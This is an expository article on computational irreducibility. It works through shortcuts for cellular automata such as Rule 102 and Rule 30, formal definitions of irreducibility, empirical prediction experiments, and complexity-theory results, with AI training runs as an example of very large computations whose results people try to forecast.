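# Computational irreducibility and the limits of forecasting what very large computations will produce

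## What it means to predict a computation

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than running the process itself. The physicist Stephen Wolfram had formulated the idea by 1984, while studying simple programs whose output looked random, and he made it central to *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He argues that traditional science relies on processes being reducible. For example, astronomers can use a formula to calculate where an idealised planet will be in a thousand years without working out its positions in between. No such formula exists for an irreducible process, so even a forecaster with the right rule and exact data must do about as much computing as the process involves.

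Researchers still disagree about how many processes have this property and how much follows from it. The answers matter to anyone who wants to predict what a very large computation will produce, whether it runs a simple program, simulates the weather or trains an AI system.

### Programs, steps, costs and shortcuts

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. Given the same starting data, it produces the same result every time. A step is one round of applying the instructions, and the work a computation takes is the total number of elementary operations it performs. Computer scientists usually state work as a function of some size n, because the rate of growth matters more than any single figure. If the work grows as n², for example, doubling n quadruples it. A shortcut is a method that gives a computation's outcome with much less work than running it step by step.

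"Much less" has to mean more than the saving from a faster machine. A programmer who packs 64 black-or-white cells into one machine word can update them together and save a factor of up to 64, but the computation needed still grows with n in the same way. Work done in advance also counts. Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind, in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), uses chess endgames to distinguish the length of a description from the work of carrying it out. The rules of chess are short, and they determine whether any position with a handful of pieces is won, drawn or lost, but generating the full table of results takes extensive computation. Looking up a result then takes almost no work, because the computation was done earlier. Storing results saves work overall when the same situation keeps recurring. Hashlife, an algorithm for the grid program called the Game of Life, stores blocks of cells with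 their later states and reuses them whenever a block recurs.

### A shortcut worked in full: Rule 102

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once, following one fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In the simplest family, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two immediate neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, one for each pattern. Each rule is named after the number this list forms when read in binary.

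| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 102 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 102 ignores the left neighbour. Wolfram Research's *Rule 102* gives a cell's new value as the sum of the centre and right cells modulo 2. This operation is XOR, written ⊕ below, and its result is 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Any value XOR itself is therefore 0, and the order of the terms makes no difference.

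Take three neighbouring cells with starting values a, b and c. After one step the first cell holds a ⊕ b and the second holds b ⊕ c. After two steps the first cell holds

(a ⊕ b) ⊕ (b ⊕ c) = a ⊕ c.

The middle term appears twice and cancels. Two steps of Rule 102 therefore amount to one step of the same rule with the neighbour two places away. The argument repeats at every doubling. Suppose that after T steps each cell equals its own start XOR the start of the cell T places to the right. Run another T steps, and the cell at position i becomes

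[start(i) ⊕ start(i+T)] ⊕ [start(i+T) ⊕ start(i+2T)] = start(i) ⊕ start(i+2T).

The claim holds for T = 1, which is the rule itself, so it holds for 2, 4, 8 and all higher powers of two.

For T = 1,024, computing one cell directly requires two cells at step 1,023, three at step 1,022, and so on back to 1,024 cells at step 1, for a total of 1 + 2 + ... + 1,024 = 524,800 cell updates. The formula replaces them with a single XOR of two starting cells. The rows that Weisstein's *Rule 102* lists for a single black starting cell agree with the formula. Without trailing zeros, they are 1, 11, 101, 1111 and 10001, so steps 2 and 4 each have two black cells, two and four places apart respectively.

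Other values of T take a little more work. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps cover it. Each jump doubles the number of starting cells involved, so the answer is the XOR of 64 starting cells. Running the rule directly would take 500,500 updates. Algebraically, if a polynomial encodes the row, one step multiplies it by (1 + x) and T steps multiply it by (1 + x) to the power T, with all coefficients taken modulo 2. Wolfram's note on additive cellular automata gives this formula for Rule 60, the mirror image of Rule 102, and traces the analysis to work he did with Olivier Martin and Andrew Odlyzko in 1983.

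### Rule 30, where nobody has found one

Rule 30 comes from the same family and is hardly more complicated. *Diagonals in elementary cellular automaton 30* has it in one expression: the new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), where OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1. From a single black cell, the first six rows are these:

```
step 0             1
step 1           1 1 1
step 2         1 1 0 0 1
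step 3       1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4     1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
step 5   1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

MathWorld's *Rule 30* lists the start of the centre column as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The sequence looks random, although the rule determines every cell.

The cancellation that made Rule 102 easy does not carry over. Modulo 2, "centre OR right" equals centre + right + centre × right, and the product is what spoils it. One step of Rule 30 is a sum of four terms. If one writes out two steps in terms of the five starting cells a, b, c, d and e, the new value of the middle cell is

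a + d + e + bd + be + cd + ce + de + bde + cde,

which has ten terms. Rule 30 with its neighbours moved two places away would give only four, a + c + e + ce.

Unlike the sum for Rule 102, this one does not simplify to the same rule with more distant neighbours. This alone proves little, because some rules with products do have shortcuts. Under Rule 34, for example, a cell is black after n steps exactly when the starting cell n places to its right was black and that cell's left neighbour was white. Nobody knows a comparable formula for the centre column of Rule 30.

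The remaining option is to run the computation. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram estimates that computing the nth centre cell of Rule 30 directly takes about n² cell updates, or roughly 10¹⁸ for the billionth cell. He has offered prize money for settling whether there is a method that takes much less computation.

Part of the Rule 30 pattern is easier to predict. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, proved that a nested structure appears along the right-hand edge, and computed the 121 rightmost non-white diagonals down to row 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). Whether Rule 30 has a shortcut therefore depends on which cells one wants to know about.

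### Four reasons a forecast can fail

Wolfram argues, in a historical note to his book, that when predictions failed, scientists mostly suspected their models or measurements, and assumed that with enough cleverness they could always derive a model's consequences. He finds an early exception in Isaac Newton, who wrote in 1684 that exact and easily calculated laws for many planets pulling on one another would exceed "the force of any human mind". Four different obstacles can hinder prediction even when the forecaster has the right rule.

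One obstacle to prediction is imperfect measurement. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow rapidly, so a forecast made from slightly wrong data soon goes badly wrong. This can happen even where a perfect shortcut exists. One example is a system that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. The result after t steps is the starting number times 2ᵗ, without its whole-number part, which can be calculated without working through the steps in between. But an error of one millionth in the starting number doubles each time, and after twenty steps it is about as large as the entire range. When Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, the starting state is known exactly, so the difficulty of predicting it comes entirely from the calculation.

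Undecidability is a stricter barrier. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input, however long the program runs. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The term applies to families of questions, typically about whether something will ever happen. The colour of Rule 30's centre cell at step n is decidable, because running the rule for n steps reveals it. The same is true of the result of any computation that runs for a fixed number of steps.

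A computation can also be hard to predict because a method that would work takes too many operations. In Sunehag's example, a program accepts exactly one string of n bits, and a search procedure tries the candidates in order until it finds that string. This can take 2ⁿ tests, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100. Each bit of the string known in advance halves the search. Sunehag adds that these counts apply to this one procedure, and that a different method might be faster.

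The last obstacle is that a shortcut may exist that nobody has thought of yet. Before anyone noticed the cancellation in Rule 102, computing step 1,024 would have seemed to take half a million updates. The digits of pi are a real example. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s people assumed nobody could compute the nth digit without all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it. The gain was smaller than it sounds, because the known methods still take work that grows at least in proportion to n.

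When a forecaster has only a slow method, it is hard to tell whether every method must be slow or a fast one has yet to be discovered. A proof that every possible method must be slow would settle the question, and so would finding a fast method. Nobody has found either for the centre column of Rule 30.

### What one may want to predict

The difficulty of a forecast also depends on what is being forecast. Exact outcomes, such as the colour of a given cell or the complete final state, are the hardest to predict. An aggregate feature, such as a total or an average, may be far easier. Wolfram counts 481 black and 519 white cells in the first thousand cells of Rule 30's centre column; in the first billion, he counts 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white. Anyone could guess from these counts, without running the rule any further, that the next billion cells will split almost evenly. But the guess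 rests on observed regularity, because nobody has proved that the split stays even.

A prediction can also be a probability, which is a different kind of answer. Rule 30 fixes the colour of every cell, so a probability of one half that the trillionth centre cell is black reflects the forecaster's ignorance. It may be perfectly calibrated and still give no help with that cell. When the starting state is random, a probability can carry information. If each starting cell of Rule 102 has a one in ten chance of being black, independently of the others, then a cell is black after 1,024 steps if exactly one of two particular starting cells was black, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

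The same example shows that extrapolating an aggregate can fail. After 1,023 steps, each cell is the XOR of 1,024 starting cells. An odd number of black cells among them is almost exactly as likely as an even number, so about half of a long row is black. The share stays within a millionth of one half at every step from 1,000 to 1,023. An observer who had measured it over that stretch would reasonably expect one half at step 1,024, but the share drops to 18%, as the formula predicts.

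### How large "very large" is

Training runs of AI systems are among the largest computations whose results people now try to forecast. Their size is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. In December 2026, Our World in Data, using data from the research institute Epoch AI, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the largest, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures that put the first GPT model, from 2018, at 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which implies about 50-million-fold growth in eight years. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

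These figures are rough. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI uses the developer's own figure if there is one and otherwise estimates from the model's design and data or from the hardware and training time. Its 90% ranges extend a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models and a factor of 31 for the most speculative. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may be missing from the list. The largest run also doesn't necessarily produce the strongest model. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

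How far such a budget reaches depends on the problem. For Rule 102, the size of the budget hardly matters. For Rule 30, if one cell update took one FLOP, the compute used in the GPT-6 Astra run would be enough to calculate the centre column to about its 31-trillionth cell. The first GPT model's budget would have reached the four-billionth, so fifty million times the compute makes the column only some 7,000 times longer. In Sunehag's search, where every unknown bit doubles the work, the same increase extends the longest searchable string from about 64 bits to about 90.

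A training run is a computation in the sense defined above. It starts from data and initial values for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and each step adjusts those values slightly. Forecasters want to predict aggregates rather than the exact final value of every parameter. Above all, they want to predict the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. They also want to know whether the finished model will be able to do a particular task, and the best available answer may be a probability.

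There are four competing views on how far forecasts of this kind can go. Wolfram holds that most processes that look complex have no shortcut, so in general the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives narrower limits, often only for the hardest inputs, but some of these limits have been proven. An argument from physics is that any computer needs energy, space and time, which puts a ceiling on what anyone can simulate. Others hold that missing ideas are the real obstacle, and that a process with no known shortcut may yet turn out to have one, sometimes through coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only large-scale features.

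## The view that most complex computations have no shortcut

Wolfram bases his case on what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He treats any process that follows definite rules as a computation, whether it takes place in a cellular automaton, a natural system or a brain. In *A New Kind of Science* (online at Wolfram Science), he asserts that there is essentially one highest level of computational sophistication, and that almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple reaches it.

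Universality is the closest thing to an exact test of sophistication. A system is universal if a suitable starting state can make it carry out any computation that any computer can perform. Some very simple systems are universal. Matthew Cook proved this for Rule 110, which belongs to the same family as Rule 30. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for determining whether a certain machine with two states and three colours was universal. A proof that it is universal came within about four months, and Wolfram counts the result as evidence for the Principle.

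Universality only guarantees that some starting states lead to sophisticated computations. Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence is much stronger, because he holds that systems with complex behaviour compute at the highest level even from typical simple starting states. In Rule 30, for example, he takes essentially any complex-looking piece of the pattern to be a computation equivalent to any other. He compares this to thermodynamics, in which many different microscopic motions all count as heat.

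### From equivalence to irreducibility

To predict a system's behaviour, a predictor must work out what the system will do faster than the system does it. Wolfram argues that this requires the predictor to perform more sophisticated computations than the system does. Scientists have usually assumed they have this advantage, since mathematics and human thought seemed far more powerful than a swirling fluid or a row of cells. If Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence is right, they have no such advantage over any system whose behaviour is complex, and in general they can only follow it step by step.

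The argument is sharper for universal systems, which can emulate any device. If some device could compute a universal system's results faster than the system itself, from every starting state, the system could emulate that device and in effect outrun itself. Wolfram concludes that irreducibility must occur in at least some cases. The argument leaves out the extra steps that emulation requires, but complexity theorists have proved results of this kind for specially built problems.

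The claim that most complex computations have no shortcut, rather than just some, depends on the Principle itself. The weak point in this reasoning is that two systems capable of the same computations can still need very different numbers of steps for a particular one. In an example from Wolfram's own prize announcement, the successive powers of 3 are written in base 6, one per row, and the digits form a complex-looking pattern that a cellular automaton generates. Row 1,000 can be found without running the automaton, because repeated squaring gives 3¹⁰⁰⁰ in 14 multiplications instead of 999. The numbers are long, but with fast multiplication the work to find row n grows only slightly faster than n, compared with n² for the automaton. Complex-looking behaviour is therefore an unreliable sign that a process has no shortcut. Wolfram concedes that nobody can know in advance how far reducibility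 goes in a given system, and that the traditional methods are always worth trying.

Any rule can be rewritten to carry out several steps at once, but Wolfram points out that the new rule is more complicated. For Rule 30, a table that gives the result of k steps needs an entry for every pattern of 2k + 1 cells. That is about two million entries for ten steps and about two trillion for twenty, and building the table adds to the total computation.

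### Pockets of reducibility

An irreducible process can still have predictable parts. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls these parts pockets of reducibility and argues that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them. He thinks science has succeeded because scientists mostly work inside such pockets.

Rule 30 has pockets of reducibility along its edges. Each diagonal parallel to the right-hand edge repeats with a period that is a power of two. The eighth diagonal, counting the edge itself as the first, has a period of 32 rows, so the eighth cell from the right in row 1,000,005 is black, like the eighth cell from the right in row 5. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives a formula for this diagonal that needs only three tests on the binary digits of the row number.

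This doesn't help with the centre column, because each centre cell lies on a different diagonal, with the cell at step n on diagonal n + 1. Nersissian proved that the periods grow without bound as the diagonals get deeper. The 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, according to *Rule 30: One Black Cell*, an October 2026 page on a hobby project's website. Each deeper diagonal also needs its own formula, and Nersissian counts the work of constructing a formula separately from the work of evaluating it.

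Wolfram thinks the limit applies to any intelligence, including AI. He argues that brains and computers are physical systems, so they have the same upper limit on sophistication as the processes they try to predict. He expects AI to help people find pockets of reducibility, although the neural networks he trained to predict a cellular automaton mostly succeeded only where its behaviour was simple. He firmly rejects the idea that AI can eventually solve all of science. In response to the suggestion that people might only ever care about questions inside the pockets, he says that they often have to deal with natural processes that raise questions outside them.

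Wolfram thinks Gödel's theorem in mathematics is much closer to irreducibility than any other proposed limit on science. He suspects that the supposed limits from chaos and quantum measurement come from incomplete analysis of the systems involved.

The idea of pockets makes the thesis hard to refute. If an AI found a fast method for a process that had looked irreducible, Wolfram could say that the AI had discovered a new pocket, or that the process had been reducible all along. A fair test needs a particular process and an exact definition of a shortcut.

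### What "no shortcut" means exactly

The usual informal statement of computational irreducibility is that the only way to know the state after n steps is to go through all n steps. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) tries to make this precise, which is difficult because the fastest program for any single n is one that has the answer stored and prints it. The claim must therefore concern a single program that works for every n.

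It must also allow for differences between machines. Zwirn and Delahaye use Turing machines, simple model computers in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. Checking whether a string of n symbols is a palindrome takes about n² steps with one tape and about n with two, so the rate at which the work grows depends partly on the type of machine.

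The hardest part of defining irreducibility is specifying the steps that every route to the result must pass through. Suppose a program runs Rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout, then reverses the colour of the one cell it needs at the end. It never goes through Rule 30's own rows, but nobody would call it a shortcut. If the definition literally requires every route to pass through the same steps, this program is enough to make Rule 30 reducible. The definition therefore has to require "nearly the same steps" and specify what counts as nearly the same.

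Zwirn and Delahaye first rejected several simpler definitions of irreducibility. One was based on the length of the description each state needs, but an automaton that only adds a black cell at each end of its row meets this definition and is trivial to predict. Another used logical depth, roughly the time it takes to produce something from its shortest description. This fails when the output is a single bit, such as the colour of the centre cell, because one bit can't be deep. They also considered requiring only that no program run faster than the automaton, but decided that this left out the idea that a program has to follow the automaton's path.

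Their final definition starts from the most efficient program that lists the states one after another. This program takes T(n) steps to reach state n, an average of T(n)/n per state. Another program follows nearly the same path if it produces a series of intermediate results in order, and one fixed converter can turn the i-th result into the true i-th state. The converter's running time must grow more slowly than T(n)/n. A process is irreducible if every program that computes its states must follow nearly the same path in this sense.

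The cap on the converter prevents it from carrying out the whole computation itself. Without the cap, a program that only counted from 1 to n would qualify as following the path. If listing n centre cells of Rule 30 takes about n² steps, the converter for the n-th cell must use far fewer than n steps. The converter for the photographic negative is easily within the cap, since it only has to flip one colour. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if a process is irreducible in their sense, no program can compute its n-th state faster than the simulation does.

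Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised the definition and separated the two ideas inside it, speed and path. His examples show how they come apart:

- To compute 3ⁿ, a program can skip most of the earlier powers by squaring.
- To compute n!, the product of the numbers from 1 to n, a natural program performs about n multiplications, but it can do them in any order and needn't pass through the earlier factorials.
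- For his candidate for true irreducibility, one takes the k-th binary digit of 3ᵏ for every k up to n, adds these digits together and keeps the first bit of the sum. He sees no way to get the answer for n without going through all the earlier ones.

The third example, like Rule 30, is only a candidate. Zwirn also has to assume that each process he considers has a best program. Manuel Blum constructed problems that have no best program, because for every program that solves one, another is much faster, though researchers generally expect natural problems not to have this property.

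Whether a process appears irreducible may also depend on how it is represented. Zwirn reports that Reisinger and colleagues rewrote a game with reducible rules in an equivalent form that appeared irreducible. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that an irreducible process can still be predictable.

### An attempt to outrun small machines

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, took a more direct approach by searching for shortcuts on a large scale. They ran all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three states and two symbols on the 21 inputs from 0 to 20, allowing each machine up to 1,000 steps to halt on each input. This gave three sequences for each machine: its outputs, its running times and the amount of tape it used.

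Many sequences had gaps where a machine hadn't halted in time. Zenil and colleagues gave the known values to a program in Mathematica that searches for a formula behind a sequence of whole numbers. If the outputs were 3, 6, 9, 12, a gap, 18 and 21, for example, the program would fill in 15. They then ran the machines for longer and compared the results with the predictions. A prediction counted as successful only if all three sequences were right for all 21 inputs.

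After discarding one of each pair of mirror-image machines, they had 1,684 left to predict. On the first attempt, the predictor got 45 wrong, and another 108 produced values it had failed to predict. For the second attempt, they adjusted the predictor and ran the machines for two million steps, which left eight failures (0.47%). These eight had the longest running times and the largest outputs, and one needed 894,481,409 steps to halt.

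There are more than four billion machines with four states, so the team drew a random sample of 56 million. They kept those whose first outputs matched a function that smaller machines also compute, and 30,955 of these had sequences with gaps worth filling. The predictor failed on 69 of the 30,955, and 40 of the failures were wrong answers. In one case a formula fitted the first 16 running times perfectly, gave 45,925 where the true value was 43,739, and was right again for the next one.

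A general-purpose formula finder outran more than 99% of the machines, but this is weaker evidence against Wolfram than it first appears, because most machines this small do very little and the filter on the four-state sample favoured easy ones. His claim concerns processes whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, and the formula finder failed on the most demanding machines.

The failures are weak evidence for him too, because they show only that the methods tried didn't work. Zenil and colleagues print the outputs of one of the eight machines, which begin 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111 and 2796223, and attribute the predictor's failure to how fast they grow. Every second number is twice the one before it plus one. The others have an obvious pattern in binary. Their digits alternate between 1 and 0 and end with a run of 1s, which is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and then 11 digits long. Their full lengths are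 5, 11, 21, 39, 73 and 139 digits, or 2ᵏ⁺² + 2k + 1 for k from 0 to 5. All eleven printed numbers fit. The pattern might break later, but a search in binary would have had a good chance of finding it. Zenil and colleagues noticed elsewhere in their data that converting binary outputs to decimal could hide a simple structure.

### Rule 30 as the test case

Wolfram's leading example is the centre column of Rule 30, grown from a single black cell. In 2019 he offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions about it: whether the column ever starts repeating, whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the n-th cell takes at least on the order of n operations. All three were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30: One Black Cell*.

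The column's first billion cells contain no repeating cycle, but this doesn't prove that it never repeats, because a system can behave irregularly for a very long time before it settles down. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays at one colour for at least the next million. Similarly, in number theory, one estimate of how many primes lie below n is too high for every n anyone has checked, yet mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low somewhere before 10³¹⁷.

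Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both end up repeating. In Rule 30, a cell's colour one step later, together with its present colour and that of its right neighbour, determines the present colour of its left neighbour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine every column to their left. If both repeated from some step onwards, every column to the left would repeat from that step with the same period. This is impossible, because a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than a full period and then turns black when the edge of the pattern arrives. Jen's theorem also covers columns that aren't adjacent, but it allows a single column to repeat, and that could be the centre column.

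In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (September 2026) ruled out the simplest kind of repetition by proving that no column settles permanently on one colour if the starting row has at least one black cell and only finitely many. He showed that if a column were white from some step onwards, the row at that step would need black cells at every sufficiently large odd distance to the left. A finite start never produces such a row, because the pattern widens by only one cell on each side per step. If a column were black from some step onwards, the rule would force the column to its left to be white from then on, which he had already ruled out.

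Condrey notes that the second half, the black case, already followed from another of Jen's 1986 theorems. His result also limits how long the centre can stay one colour. If all the black cells in a row lie within w places of the centre, the centre keeps its colour for at most w + 2 rows, counting that one. But the proof doesn't exclude a centre column that eventually alternates between black and white, or one that repeats with any longer period. No such bound is possible for alternation, because a wide enough starting row can produce any chosen sequence of centre colours, however long. The first prize question therefore remains open.

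In the first billion cells, black cells outnumber white cells by 50,076. In a billion tosses of a fair coin, one side typically leads by about 31,600, and a lead of 50,000 or more occurs about one time in nine, so this count is consistent with a fair coin. Wolfram also found that all 4,194,304 possible blocks of 22 cells appear within the first 59 million steps.

Balance can be proved for a different starting state, a row in which a fair coin toss sets each cell. Any later cell is then black with a probability of exactly one half. This is because the cell at step t is the XOR of the starting cell t places to its left and some function of the other starting cells, and the coin toss for that first cell is independent of the rest. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) contains the same result, though its proof relies on a lemma that can fail when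 the two terms of the XOR depend on each other. As the paper states, the result doesn't carry over to a single black starting cell, which involves no coin tosses and gives one fixed sequence.

The third question, whether there is a shortcut, bears most directly on irreducibility. A proof that no shortcut exists would also answer the first question by showing that the column never repeats, because a column that eventually repeated would be easy to compute far ahead. An imbalance between the colours would matter much less, because it would allow only a constant factor of compression.

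A yes to the prize question would still allow a method much faster than the direct one, which takes n² updates. A method that took n¹·⁵ would do less than 1/30,000 of the work at the billionth cell, and the answer could still be yes. Wolfram calls the choice of n as the threshold somewhat arbitrary. He knows of no method whose work grows as a lower power than n², although he doesn't doubt that regularities in the two-dimensional pattern could bring the effort below n². His formal version of the question is slightly stricter than the wording, because a yes requires that no method keep its work within a fixed multiple of n. A method that took exactly 5n operations would be compatible with a yes to the question in words but would make the formal answer no.

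Wolfram strongly suspects there is no shortcut for computing the center column of Rule 30. He has applied many statistical tests to the column, searched classes of simple programs for one that would detect a regularity, and tried to train neural networks to compute it, all without success. For years Mathematica used Rule 30 to produce its random numbers, and no user reported a genuine failure of randomness. He doubts that storing and reusing blocks would help much, since all blocks seem to occur about equally often.

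Most of this is evidence that the column looks random, not that it has no shortcut. Standard encryption can generate random-looking data by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The output passes the same kinds of statistical test, but anyone with the key can go straight to the billionth block by encrypting that one number. A forecaster who knows Rule 30 is like someone with the key. Nobody who knew the rule has found a way to jump ahead in more than forty years, and that does count in favour of irreducibility.

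Wolfram expects that Rule 30 is universal, but nobody has proved it, and a proof wouldn't settle whether its centre column has a shortcut. It would show that for any given computation, some starting state makes Rule 30 perform it, but the single black cell might not be one of those states. Ruling out a shortcut takes a lower bound, which is a proof that every possible program needs at least a certain amount of work. Wolfram says that almost all the lower bounds proved so far for explicit computations are little more than the time it takes to read the input. Such a bound would be tiny for the billionth centre cell, where the input is a number with 30 binary digits and the direct method takes about 10¹⁸ cell updates.

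## What complexity theory proves about shortcuts

Complexity theorists have proved lower bounds for some problems, but no one has yet proved a comparable bound for Rule 30. Each theorem covers an exactly defined problem and type of machine, and most concern only the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. These limits are much narrower than Wolfram's claim about complex processes in general, but unlike his claim, they don't rest on an unproven principle.

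### Turning a predictor against itself

The oldest result of this kind is that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing published this result, the undecidability of the halting problem, in the 1930s. Suppose such a predictor existed. A programmer could then write a program, D, that takes the text of a program and runs the predictor to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If the prediction is "stops", D runs forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor is wrong about D. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, points out that more computing power can't remove the contradiction, so the limit applies to AI as well.

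Forecasters usually want to know what a computation will do within a fixed number of steps. That is always decidable, but the same trick limits how fast a predictor can be. Suppose a predictor can tell, in at most 400,000 steps, whether any program will answer "yes" within a million steps. A new version of D takes a program's text, uses the predictor to forecast what that program will answer when given its own text, and then gives the opposite answer. If copying the text and reversing the answer take 1,000 steps, D always finishes within 401,000, about 600,000 steps before the limit. When D receives its own text, it answers "no" if the prediction is "yes" and "yes" otherwise, so the predictor is wrong either way.

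The contradiction disappears only if the predictor is so slow that D can't finish in time. A predictor that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about as long as the program itself. For a single time limit, a predictor could avoid this slowdown by storing the answers in a vast table, because D would have to contain the table and could no longer copy its own text in 1,000 steps. The general theorem is therefore about one predictor that works for time limits of any length.

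Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns developed this argument into the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It guarantees that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, there are yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in about n³ steps but no program can solve in n² steps. The problems in the proof amount to predicting what a given program will do within a time limit.

The theorem has some slack because even a predictor that simply runs the program has overhead, since a machine with a fixed number of tapes has to simulate machines with any number of them. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) uses the classic bound on this overhead, which is that a two-tape machine can reproduce t steps of any multitape machine in about t log t steps. The theorem therefore separates two time limits only if they differ by more than a logarithmic factor, which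 is about 40 for a trillion steps. Constant factors aside, the proof leaves open whether a fully general predictor needs one trillion steps or forty trillion, but it rules out one that always finishes within a billion.

The theorem fills a gap in Wolfram's argument that a universal system can't predict its own behaviour faster than it runs, which didn't account for the time emulation takes. But the theorem guarantees only that every fast predictor fails on some program, and the program used in the proof contains the predictor that fails on it. Weather models aren't built this way. Computing the centre column of Rule 30 doesn't have this form either, so the theorem gives no lower bound on the time it takes.

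### Rice's theorem and actual systems

People sometimes cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 to support much broader claims about unpredictability. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the word "flood". To find out whether some program A stops, one could write a program B that runs A, discards its output and then prints "flood". B prints the word if and only if A stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

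Rice's theorem implies that no general method can tell, for every program, whether some program can produce the same results in time proportional to n. The theorem applies because the answer depends only on the results, not on how the original program obtains them. People have to look for such shortcuts case by case, as with Rule 102.

The usual reply to the broader claims is that actual systems aren't arbitrary programs. A program whose only instruction is to print "flood" is trivial to predict, and Rice's theorem is compatible with a checker that is right about every weather model anyone will ever write. Zhang likewise notes that these limits rule out a guarantee for all inputs, but individual cases may still be solvable. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions with a time limit, such as whether a program prints "flood" within its first billion steps.

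This reply is correct, but it only removes a bad argument for unpredictability. Predicting a particular weather model's output might still take about as much computing as running the model, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether it does. Undecidability also arises in programs that weren't contrived to produce it. Rule 110 is universal, so no program can decide, for every starting row and every pattern, whether the row will ever produce the pattern.

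### What P-completeness implies for Rule 110

Researchers have also studied how much parallel computing can help. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NC contains the problems in P that processors working in parallel can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

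Predicting Rule 102 is in NC. A cell's value after 1,023 steps is determined by 1,024 starting cells. 512 processors can combine these in pairs to get 512 values in one round, 256 in the next, and so on, reaching the answer in ten rounds.

A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it efficiently. A very fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give one for all of P, and P would equal NC. The standard example is circuit value, the problem of finding the output of a given network of AND, OR and NOT gates from its inputs. To prove that predicting a cellular automaton is P-complete, researchers show how to build any such network into its starting pattern. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* does this for automata in which neighbouring cells vote on each cell's next state, and *Lattice Gas Prediction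 is P-complete* does it for two simplified models of a fluid, in which particles move along a grid and collide.

Small changes to a rule can move it from one class to the other. In a "freezing" automaton, a cell that has changed colour never changes back. The prediction problem for every one-dimensional freezing automaton is in NC. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) proves that prediction is P-complete for a two-dimensional automaton built from a one-dimensional freezing rule.

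Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal translates a Turing machine into a tag system, which repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end, and then translates the tag system into patterns of black and white cells. The hard part was making this translation efficient. Cook (2009) recounts in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* that people originally assumed the simulation needed exponential time. If they had been right, 1,000 steps of a Turing machine could have taken something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps of Rule 110, and a fast way to predict Rule 110 would have had little bearing on ordinary computations.

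In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine in polynomial time. The figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine in about t² log t steps, or about ten million for t = 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 from a given starting row is therefore P-complete. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) describes Rule 110 as the simplest cellular automaton for which anyone has proved this.

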